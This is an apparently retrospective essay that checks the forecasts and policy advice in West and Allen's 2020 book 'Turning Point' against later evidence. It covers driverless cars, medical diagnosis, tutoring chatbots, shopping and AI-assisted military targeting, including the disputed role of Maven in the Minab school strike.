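# "Turning Point" (2020) by Darrell West and John Allen: How Its AI Forecasts and Policy Advice Have Held Up

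## What did the book claim, and which of its claims can be tested?

*Turning Point* (2020), by Darrell West and John Allen, is a book about how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence (AI). The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published it on 28 July 2020 with the subtitle *Policymaking in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. West, a political scientist who had taught at Brown University, directed governance studies at Brookings. Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, was its president.

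The book has 277 pages and nine chapters. The first chapter explains what AI is. The next five each cover one field: health care, education, transport, online commerce and defense. The seventh covers the "techlash", meaning public hostility to technology companies and their products. The last two contain ethical safeguards for companies and a long list of policy recommendations. A glossary follows.

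Much of this began as a shorter report, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (West and Allen, 2018), which surveyed AI in finance, national security, health care, criminal justice, transport and city government, and ended with nine recommendations. The book takes its definition of AI from that report, along with several facts, including a 2017 survey in which only 17 percent of 1,500 American business leaders said they were familiar with AI. Some of the book's description of AI in 2020 therefore relied on information from 2017.

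West and Allen's policy advice changed more between 2018 and 2020 than the evidence did. In a 2018 report, they warned that regulating individual algorithms would limit innovation and that European data rules were putting European manufacturers at a disadvantage. By 2020 they wanted stronger government oversight, outside audits of algorithms and a clearer definition of corporate culpability. Amazon had paid for the 2018 report, and Allen sat on the board of one AI company, SparkCognition, and advised another. Brookings disclosed the funding and Allen's roles at the end of the report.

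### The thesis

West and Allen's central claim is that public policy will decide whether AI turns out well or badly. In the transcript of the launch event, Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), West called policy "the crucial variable". He said he and Allen were "pretty confident" about society's prospects if appropriate action was taken in the near future, but that without it "we could go off the rails pretty quickly." Allen was slightly more pessimistic. He did not expect AI to bring utopia, but he thought that in the wrong hands it could bring something close to the opposite.

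The book's claim that AI's effects depend on policy is hard to disprove. If AI goes well, a defender can say that the policy was appropriate, and if it goes badly, that it wasn't. Nobody can introduce the same technology to the same country twice under different laws to check. The book's idea of policy is also very broad. Its opening chapter, *What Is AI?* (West and Allen, 2020), lists corporate self-policing and public opinion alongside laws, regulation and legal liability as ways people keep control of technology, which covers nearly everything a society might do. West and Allen's reassurance that AI poses little danger to people "as long as these systems conform to human-based values" is close to true by definition.

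One way to test the thesis is to compare it with its obvious rival, the view that technology companies decide how AI turns out and governments mostly react. West and Allen partly concede this view when they write that many technology decisions have moved from governments to private firms, though they hoped governments would take some of them back. The thesis would look weak if a few laboratories made the most important choices after 2020 while legislatures did not act, and the results were good anyway. It would also look weak if governments followed the book's advice and the harms occurred regardless. Comparing countries that regulated AI with countries that did not can help a little, but they differ in too many other ways for a clean experiment.

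### The kind of AI the authors had in mind

AI has "no single authoritative definition", according to the *Glossary* of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. West and Allen took theirs from two Indian engineers, Shukla Shubhendu and Jaiswal Vijay, who define AI as machines that respond to stimulation as people traditionally would, given the human "capacity for contemplation, judgment, and intention".

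From this they derived three features of AI. Intentionality means acting on live data and doing more than responding mechanically, as when a trading program spots a tiny difference in stock prices and buys. Intelligence means finding patterns in data and using them to make decisions; their example is a system that assigns pupils to schools. Adaptability means adjusting as conditions change, as when one car alerts others on the road to a pothole.

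This definition is broad. One of West and Allen's examples of intentional AI is a sensor that detects whether someone is in a room and turns the heating up or down. If that counts, the claim that many industries already used AI in 2020 was very likely to be true.

A second distinction, between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), matters more for judging the book's foresight. According to *Responding to Fears of AI*, Thomas Hemphill's 2021 review for the Cato Institute, West and Allen regard all AI of their time as narrow, meaning that it supports specific processes with well-defined rules and has no common sense. Hemphill reports that they saw AGI as an aspiration; it would have cognitive abilities similar to a person's and also "a sense of consciousness". He places the distinction in the first chapter, but the chapter that Brookings posted online does not contain it, so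 it may come from elsewhere in the book.

West and Allen defined narrow AI and AGI again in October 2021, when they revised their online glossary for Brookings. They wrote that narrow AI performs "a single task or a narrow set of tasks" and cannot generalize from what it has learned. AGI, in their definition, performs a wide variety of tasks and switches between them as people do. They wrote that experts disagreed over whether developing AGI would take "50 or 100 years or more".

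The two versions of AGI lead to very different scores. The version in Hemphill's review is almost impossible to test because it requires consciousness, and a machine could do any amount of intellectual work without anyone being able to show that it is conscious. The 2021 version describes behavior, and part of it came true quickly. Thirteen months after the revision, the public could ask one program for a poem, a tax explanation and a working piece of code in the same conversation. The glossary also says that AGI would exceed human capabilities, which that program did not do in every area. West and Allen's categories didn't include a general-purpose tool like this one, which was neither a single-task program nor the superintelligence of the movies.

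### Language models and the book's timing

That tool was a language model, and some background helps explain why it fits the book's scheme so badly. Most modern AI relies on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. To build a program that detects tumors, engineers show it thousands of scans that doctors have labeled. For each scan, they compare the program's guess with the label and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the next guess slightly more accurate. A neural network is such a program with its parameters arranged in layers, and deep learning uses many layers.

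A language model learns in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. After "the ambulance took her to the", it should give "hospital" a high probability and "violin" a low one. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next word, adjusts the parameters, and repeats this with new cases many billions of times. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

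Predicting text well across so much writing requires considerable grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, so one model can translate, summarize and write programs without separate training for each task. Developers usually turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on human ratings of its answers.

Generative AI is the larger family of models that produce text, images, code or other content on request. Many image generators use diffusion, which Open Casebook's *Glossary* defines as starting from random noise and refining it step by step into a picture. In an older design, the generative adversarial network, one neural network makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and both improve as they compete.

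West and Allen saw generated content chiefly as forgery. Their opening chapter discusses deepfakes, artificial videos or images of people doing things they never did, and describes an app that produced fake nude pictures of women. The language software in the chapter analyzes text for meaning or runs in devices such as Amazon's Alexa, which let people "order pizza, pay bills, or request music". The first version of the glossary, which Brookings (2020) published in the month of the book's release, describes chatbots as tools for "frequently asked questions or routine inquiries". The chapter mentions neither GPT nor language models. The other eight chapters could still mention them in passing, but a reader would expect an introduction called "What Is AI?" to cover a technology that West and Allen thought important.

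A good part of this is excusable given when the book was written. Brookings Institution Press (2020) had announced it for June. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the first language model to impress people well outside the field, on 28 May 2020, and gave selected outside developers access to the model on 11 June. The typesetter's stamps on the pages of the first chapter read 2 June and 12 June, so West and Allen were correcting proofs by the time anyone outside OpenAI could try GPT-3. ChatGPT, which made such a model available to the general public, came out on 30 November 2022, 28 months after the book.

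That excuse is weaker than it seems, though. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had made headlines in 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. West and Allen also revised the glossary in October 2021, more than a year after GPT-3 came out, to add concepts that had come up since the book. The revised glossary has entries for the metaverse, Zoom bombing and Zoom fatigue, but none for language models or generative AI. The closest is the entry on generative adversarial networks, which includes a warning that they can produce fake "data, text, or images" that people would struggle to tell from the real thing. West and Allen, like many others, missed the importance of language models when the evidence was public.

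### Sorting and scoring the claims

West and Allen made claims of four kinds, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of claim | Example | Who made it | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of AI in 2020 | Software assigns pupils to schools | West and Allen, in the book | Evidence from 2020 or earlier |
| Forecast by the authors | Driverless vehicles will reach taxi and trucking firms before private buyers | West, at the Brookings launch | The record since 2020 |
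| Estimate borrowed from others | AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 | The consultancy PwC, whom West and Allen cite | Economic data for 2030, and a way to isolate AI's share |
| Conditional forecast | If Democrats win the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2020, a national privacy law will follow | One of the authors, at the Brookings launch | The condition, which came true in January 2021 |

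The third column matters because some of the boldest statements are not in the book, or are not the authors' own. The driverless-vehicle and privacy-law forecasts in the table come from the launch event. The remark that it would be "generations" before people had to worry about a malevolent machine comes from the podcast transcript, Brookings' *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020). The transcript attributes it to Allen, though the speaker labels are not always reliable. People speak more loosely in interviews than they write, so it would be unfair to hold the book to every answer West and Allen gave while promoting it. They are responsible only for choosing the figures they borrowed and for how much weight they put on them.

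Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim is *borne out* if it had come true by December 2026 and within any deadline it set. It is *partly borne out* if the direction was right but the scale, timing or place was off. It is *not borne out* if the deadline passed without the event, or if the reverse happened. It *cannot be tested* if its date is still in the future, if its condition was never met, or if its wording fits any outcome. PwC's estimate cannot be tested until at least 2030, and probably not afterwards either, because nobody can observe the world economy of 2030 without AI. Recommendations get no verdict, because advice is neither true nor false. They are judged by whether anyone followed them and whether they suited the technology that came.

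A fair number of the book's claims will be too vague to test. The book gives few dates and no probabilities. The future dates in the first chapter come from others: a PwC projection for 2030, China's target of leading the world in AI by the same year, and a French plan for military spending by 2022. West and Allen's own predictions tend to use "could" and "likely". For example, they write that people can keep control of AI and "are likely to do so in the future". They don't say whether that means a 60% or a 99% chance, or by what year the prediction would have failed. At the book's launch, the moderator asked whether policy would ever catch up with AI. West said yes, "Because it always has", but he gave no deadline, so his prediction can't be proven wrong.

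West and Allen can reasonably say that they set out to write a guide for policymakers, not a book of predictions. Andy Fitch, who interviewed West about the book, credited it with studying particular fields and avoiding "reductive predictions" about utopia or dystopia. Allen said at the launch that he wanted something almost anyone could consult to learn how AI would affect transport, health care or education. A guide can do that well without giving dates, and it would be harsh to fault one for missing a product that hardly anyone foresaw.

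Policy advice also rests on assumptions about how AI will work, and these can be checked against the record as well as dated predictions can. West told Fitch that programmers should annotate their code as they write it, because an AI system may have millions of lines and outsiders need to see where the important decisions were made. This is sensible if the decisions are in the code, as West assumed, but in a language model they are mostly in the parameters, which are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote or could annotate.

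## Were the forecasts for transport, health care, education and shopping borne out?

West's clearest forecast was about driverless vehicles. At the Brookings launch in August 2020, he said progress had slowed and that a few years earlier people had expected many of these vehicles in major cities by 2020. He didn't expect them to reach the consumer market in "the next few years". He thought they would come first to ride-hailing, taxis and trucking, and that long-distance trucking suited them especially well.

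### Driverless taxis and trucks

Both parts of West's forecast, on taxis and on private buyers, are *borne out*. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a robotaxi service with no human driver in the car in Phoenix in 2020. It reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The systems widely on sale to private buyers, such as Ford's BlueCruise, still required a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

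The forecast was fairly safe, though. West and Allen had already written in 2018 that every major ride-hailing company was exploring driverless cars. A taxi company can spread the high cost of sensors over many rides a day and keep its cars on familiar streets, while a private buyer wants a car that goes anywhere.

West's choice of companies, Uber and Lyft, held up less well. Uber handed its driverless unit to the startup Aurora in December 2020, and Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary the following year. Uber later returned to driverless cars as a booking service for other companies' vehicles. *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*, in Planning Magazine, describes how its writer ordered an Uber in Austin in the summer of 2025 and got a Jaguar with nobody at the wheel.

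Driverless trucks have advanced more slowly than driverless cars. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Its trucks had covered about 100,000 driverless miles by that October. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars were covering over 4 million miles a week in March 2026, which is several times Aurora's total every day. The trucking forecast is *partly borne out*. In Brookings' *How autonomous vehicles could change cities* (2025), West himself wrote that driverless cars and trucks were appearing after "many years of delays".

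West also expected driverless cars to need more help from government than they got. He told Fitch that the benefits would require "significant investments in redesigning our cities and transportation networks", including traffic lights that respond to sensors in the road. Five years later, he wrote that most cities still ran their lights on fixed timers. Waymo expanded anyway, using detailed maps and sensors on its cars, though it drives only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's expansion counts a little against the book's thesis that public policy is the crucial variable, although the company could only operate in states that let it.

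Public fear has also mattered less than West expected. On the Brookings podcast, he said only about 21 percent of Americans were willing to ride in a driverless vehicle, and called this a "tremendous problem for the auto industry". A taxi service with a small fleet can fill its cars with the minority who are willing. Fear could still become a problem if companies try to sell driverless cars to everyone.

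### Are driverless cars safer?

West said in 2020 that driverless cars were "definitely safer" than cars with human drivers. He argued that human error plays a part in about 90 percent of accidents, and that software doesn't get drunk or distracted. That doesn't prove driverless cars are safer, because software can make mistakes that a sober person wouldn't. Driverless cars had also driven too few miles at the time to check his claim.

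Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77, so its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

Waymo's researchers estimate the human injury crash rate from police records of crashes on similar streets in the same cities. They raise the number of injury crashes to account for the roughly 32 percent that people don't report, and they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. These adjustments greatly affect the comparison. Waymo's own injury crash rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so most of the difference between cities in Waymo's safety advantage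 comes from the human estimate.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had similar overall results. It covered crashes from 2021 to 2024 and excluded those an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police, such as minor scrapes. Waymo had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. It also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, however, the reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35 percent, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

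*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS study, reports that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human drivers. This is evidence against the idea that cautious robotaxis cause other drivers to run into them. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

West's safety claim is *borne out* for Waymo on city streets, but he made it about driverless vehicles in general. No other company publishes the mileage that researchers need to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have had problems. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the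 country, for the second time that year. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

### How far away are the 11,000 lives?

According to Hemphill's review for the Cato Institute, West and Allen cite an estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that driverless vehicles would save 11,000 American lives a year if fully deployed. Full deployment is still a long way off.

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Dividing Waymo's driverless miles, from all years together, by that figure gives:

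271.3 million ÷ 3.3 trillion ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008 percent.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven, in total, about one mile for every 12,000 that Americans drive in a single year. At 4 million miles a week, it would drive 208 million a year, or about one mile in 16,000. If the 11,000 lives saved were spread evenly over all the driving in the country, one life would be saved for every 300 million miles, and Waymo would have saved about one person so far.

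Growth won't close this gap soon. Planning Magazine gives an expected fleet of about 350,000 robotaxis by 2035, while the United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles. Even if all the robotaxis operated there and each drove ten times as far as an ordinary car, they would do only about 1 percent of the country's driving.

The estimate of 11,000 lives saved a year therefore cannot be tested, and it may be too low. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so saving 11,000 would cut deaths by just over a quarter, and Waymo has cut serious crashes by a far larger share. But nobody knows whether Waymo's results would carry over to freeways, country roads and snow. The book's claim that driverless cars would save $121 billion a year by easing congestion also depends on wide deployment.

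The AI that drives these cars is mostly the narrow kind that the book described, built for a single job. It works much as West explained at the launch, by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo still insists in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone aren't enough. Generative AI has a supporting role. In February 2026, Waymo announced that it was using a Google DeepMind model to simulate rare events so that its software could practice on them.

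### Diagnosis

Hemphill lists skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and breast cancer among the book's examples of AI in diagnosis. West and Allen also argued on economic grounds, in their 2018 report, that software could do much of the work of reading medical images. A radiologist who charges $100 an hour and carefully reads four images an hour would cost $250,000 for 10,000 images.

The best test so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read every woman's images, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other, software first scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the spots the software had marked as suspicious.

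Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was about the same.

Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. A better measure of screening is the number of cancers that appear between one screening and the next, since many of these are dangerous ones that the first screening missed. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the software missed many more dangerous cancers.

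The forecast for diagnosis is *borne out* by narrow AI, at least in breast screening. The savings were smaller than West and Allen's calculation suggests, because a radiologist still looked at every woman's images. They would be smaller again in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. The trial also didn't record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether medical AI trained on unrepresentative data works less well for some groups, as West and Allen feared it would.

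### Drug discovery

At the launch, West said that researchers were using AI to search the scientific literature for compounds that could treat Covid. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, had already used AI to search the company's database of medical research and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials later showed that the drug reduced deaths among hospitalized Covid patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for such patients in May 2022.

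New drugs are harder, because someone has to design the molecule and then prove that it is safe and works. The AI-designed drug furthest along is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and generative AI to design the molecule. In an early trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The results are encouraging, but the groups were very small.

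On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three or four years if all goes well, about a decade after the book was published.

West and Allen were right that AI would find promising drugs. Their claim that it would also get new drugs to market sooner is at best *partly borne out*. AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but trials still take months or years to show whether patients are getting better. The book also expected AI to speed up trials, but rentosertib's timetable gives little sign of this.

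### Home monitoring

West told Fitch that wearable devices would send heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar readings to a doctor, who might spot a problem, such as an irregular heartbeat, before the patient felt anything. He said this would save "significant money" and improve care.

Devices can find irregular heartbeats, but it is less clear whether this helps patients. In a Danish trial called LOOP, doctors implanted heart monitors in 1,501 older people at risk of stroke and compared them with 4,503 who received ordinary care. Jesper Hastrup Svendsen and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2021 that doctors found atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes, in 32 percent of the monitored group and 12 percent of the others. Strokes or related blood clots affected 4.5 percent of the monitored group and 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to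 chance. Many of the extra cases of atrial fibrillation were probably too mild to need treatment.

The forecast about remote health monitoring is *partly borne out*. Such monitoring is now in use, mostly with simple narrow AI or ordinary software, but the savings are doubtful. Medicare, the US health program for older people, paid more than $500 million for remote monitoring in 2024, and the monitoring would have to prevent many hospital stays to recoup that money.

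### Radiologists and other workers

On the podcast, West said that radiologists were "going to be at risk" because AI could read scans quite accurately. He also expected ethicists to be in demand.

In 2025, American hospitals couldn't find enough radiologists. Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress* that training programs had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions, 4 percent more than in 2024. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. West gave no date, so his forecast could still prove right, but so far the reverse has happened and it is *not borne out*.

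West was right about the technology but wrong about radiologists' jobs. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also talk to other doctors, supervise scans and train junior staff. When scans become faster and cheaper to read, doctors order more of them. West considered neither point in his answer, though he was far from alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

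West was more careful about work in general. He said some entry-level jobs were at risk, but he worried less about lost jobs than about people lacking the skills for new ones. He expected workers to need new skills at 30, 40, 50 and 60. Some evidence supports his concern about entry-level jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated from payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Other economists suspect that higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring explain part of the fall.

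These young workers include programmers, whereas West had expected AI to take over tasks that were "repetitive, boring and dangerous". He seems to have become more worried about job losses since. In May 2025 he wrote that entry-level jobs in taxi driving and ride-hailing would probably disappear. His list of publications, *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West*, also includes a July 2025 piece called *Ways to Help Workers Suffering From AI-Related Job Losses*.

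### Education

West predicted personalized learning, in which software would let each student work at their own pace and teachers would spend more time on problem-solving. At the launch, Allen said that virtual and augmented reality would change learning in ways "we could never have imagined".

Students did get personal tutors, but these were chatbots that they mostly found for themselves. In a 2025 survey for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, Josh Freeman found that 92 percent of UK undergraduates used AI, up from 66 percent a year earlier. They most often asked it to explain concepts and summarize articles. Headsets still play only a minor role in most classrooms.

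How much students learn this way depends on the design of the tutor. Greg Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), tested one with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson with the AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. The instructors had given it worked solutions and told it to go one step at a time. But the trial covered only two lessons, and students were tested right afterwards.

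In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a less encouraging result from nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on math practice problems than those without one. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. Many had asked the chatbot for the answers during practice. A second version, which gave teacher-written hints, improved practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

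Both experiments used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models are much better at math, but students can copy from them just as easily, so the problem remains. The forecast is *partly borne out*. Personalized teaching arrived and can work very well, but it came from generative AI, and much of it happens outside the classrooms that West wanted to reorganize.

### Shopping

The book's account of shopping has held up unevenly. West and Allen cite an estimate that recommendations drive 35 percent of Amazon's sales, but this describes narrow AI that was already well established in 2020 and is not a forecast. The opening chapter also praises Amazon's stores without cashiers and Walmart's plan for 3,900 robots. Walmart dropped its shelf-scanning robots in November 2020, four months after the book came out, and Amazon announced in January 2026 that it would close its Amazon Go stores. Drone delivery,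 which West and Allen wanted cities to try to relieve traffic, has grown but is still small. In June 2025, Walmart and the drone company Wing said they would add it at 100 of Walmart's roughly 4,600 US stores. The biggest change came from generative AI. The chapter describes people telling Alexa to order a pizza, which requires the customer to decide what to buy. OpenAI's Dots, which the company opened on 2 December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month, can browse the web and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

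## Has war sped up as Allen predicted, and have humans stayed in control?

Allen's biggest forecast was that AI would make war so fast that a side with a human in the decision process would be at a disadvantage. He called this "hyperwar". The word is older, but Allen and Amir Husain, the founder of SparkCognition, gave it this meaning in a 2017 article, *On Hyperwar*. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes their definition, a conflict in which human decision making is "almost entirely absent" from the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop.

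### How the loop works

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, described combat as a cycle that each side repeats: observe, orient, decide and act. AI can shorten every stage. Suppose an army is hunting a truck that launches missiles. The army observes by collecting pictures from drones and satellites, and software can search them for trucks much faster than a room full of analysts can. It orients by working out whether a truck is a launcher and what is near it, and software can compare the picture with intercepted calls and earlier reports. A commander then decides what to do, perhaps choosing from a short list that software has drawn up. The army acts by firing, and software can guide the weapon or even pick the target.

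Speed matters because targets can move. If a truck drives off after 20 minutes, an army that needs an hour to strike will miss it. Allen told the Brookings podcast that the side that decides and acts faster generally wins, often regardless of the size of the armies.

A simple example shows why Allen thought humans would become a handicap. If each of the loop's four stages takes 15 minutes, the whole loop takes an hour. If software cuts three stages to a minute each but a person still makes the decision, the loop takes 18 minutes, 15 of them for the decision. An enemy that also automates the decision, cutting it to a minute, needs only four minutes in total.

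In Brookings' *Policymaking and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the transcript of a later event, Allen said he wanted people to stay in control, but warned that Russia would not feel the same constraint. He proposed that the military select commanders early in their careers and train them to be comfortable making quick decisions and accepting the courses of action that software offered.

In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain also gave a weaker definition of hyperwar, which did not depend on autonomous weapons alone. They wrote that its speed would come about equally from AI that analyzes intelligence and AI that helps commanders decide, even if people still controlled the weapons. This definition is much easier to meet than the one from 2017.

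### Maintenance and supply

Allen thought most military AI would never fire a weapon. On the podcast, he imagined a firewall with combat on one side and jobs such as maintenance, supply and medical care on the other. He agreed with the host that a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would barely reduce AI's effect on the US military.

His best example was an aircraft that detects a failing part in flight and reports it to the ground. By the time the aircraft lands, the mechanics have the part and the right pages of the manual. He also expected software to estimate how much fuel a tank battle would use and how many burn patients to prepare for.

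Predictive maintenance is sensible, but the military has been slow to adopt it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2022 that the services had made only limited progress, although Pentagon policy had called for the practice for years.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine supports Allen and Husain's forecasts about cheap drones more than their forecasts about speed. In 2018 they warned that air defenses were not designed to stop large numbers of small, low-flying aircraft, and both armies in Ukraine have since found this to be true. Husain had also told C4ISRNET in 2017 that countries with poorly defended warships "might as well never have these ships leave port". Ukraine, which had hardly any navy, used missiles and explosive sea drones to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from its main base in Crimea.

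But people steered most of those drones by remote control. Developers automated part of the flight largely because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Their software takes over for the last part of the flight, after the pilot has chosen a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

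That is a large military advantage, but it isn't hyperwar, because the software helps the drone arrive while a person still decides what it attacks. Faster targeting also didn't produce a quick victory. Both sides had drones watching the front, so anything that moved was in danger, and the line shifted slowly for years. Allen's rule is about being faster than the enemy, so it hardly applies when both sides speed up.

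Allen seems to think the war in Ukraine has strengthened his case. He discussed it in March 2026 on the podcast *Summation with Auren Hoffman*, in an episode titled "Retired 4-star General John Allen on Iran, AI hyperwar, and Taiwan's future". One topic listed in the show notes is why Ukraine is accelerating "the autonomous weapons timeline" faster than any defense department predicted. The notes also describe Allen as a strategic adviser to Microsoft, so he still has a commercial interest in the subject.

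### Maven and the war in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military used Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find Islamic State targets in drone video. Palantir, a data company, now supplies a much broader version. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

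Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, described the purpose of AI tools in almost the same terms as Allen. He said they let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that in the Second World War and Vietnam, it could take up to six months to get from collecting intelligence to bombing a target. Husain told the magazine that AI was shortening the military's OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

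The opening of the war also fits a 2017 forecast by Husain that cyberattacks would disable the air defenses of less advanced countries. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that US Space Command and Cyber Command acted first, to disrupt and blind Iran's defenses.

The people making these claims have a stake in them. Cooper was describing his own operation, and Husain was assessing his own prediction. Palantir's chief technology officer was also advertising his product when he called the campaign the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, in an interview quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). The figure of 1,000 targets is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country that chooses when to start a war can prepare its target list beforehand. A better test of the OODA loop would be how quickly American forces found and hit targets that appeared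 after the war began.

Speed did not settle the war, either. More than three months after it started, the journalist Missy Ryan told a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, that the two sides were in something like a ceasefire, which they kept testing.

The forecast of hyperwar is *partly borne out*. AI has sped up intelligence and targeting, as the 2018 article predicted, but the 2017 definition of hyperwar also requires people to be out of the decision loop, and they are still in it. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre still described war too fast for humans as "a possible future". He also asked how anyone would stop such a war from escalating, or end it, a problem that is easy to miss given Allen's focus on winning.

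### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The fullest account of the causes of the strike is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which cites officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further by naming only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

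Others dispute how much AI mattered. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, who commanded in Afghanistan before Allen, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

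Bad information can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had put the wrong building on the target list and out-of-date databases did not reveal the mistake. An analyst using old pictures of Minab might also have chosen the school.

Speed makes this kind of mistake harder to catch, though. Relying on old imagery is a failure to observe, and mistaking a school for a military site is a failure to orient. Deciding and acting faster corrects neither failure and leaves people less time to notice it. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of the British think tank RUSI said that commanders in Iran were under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

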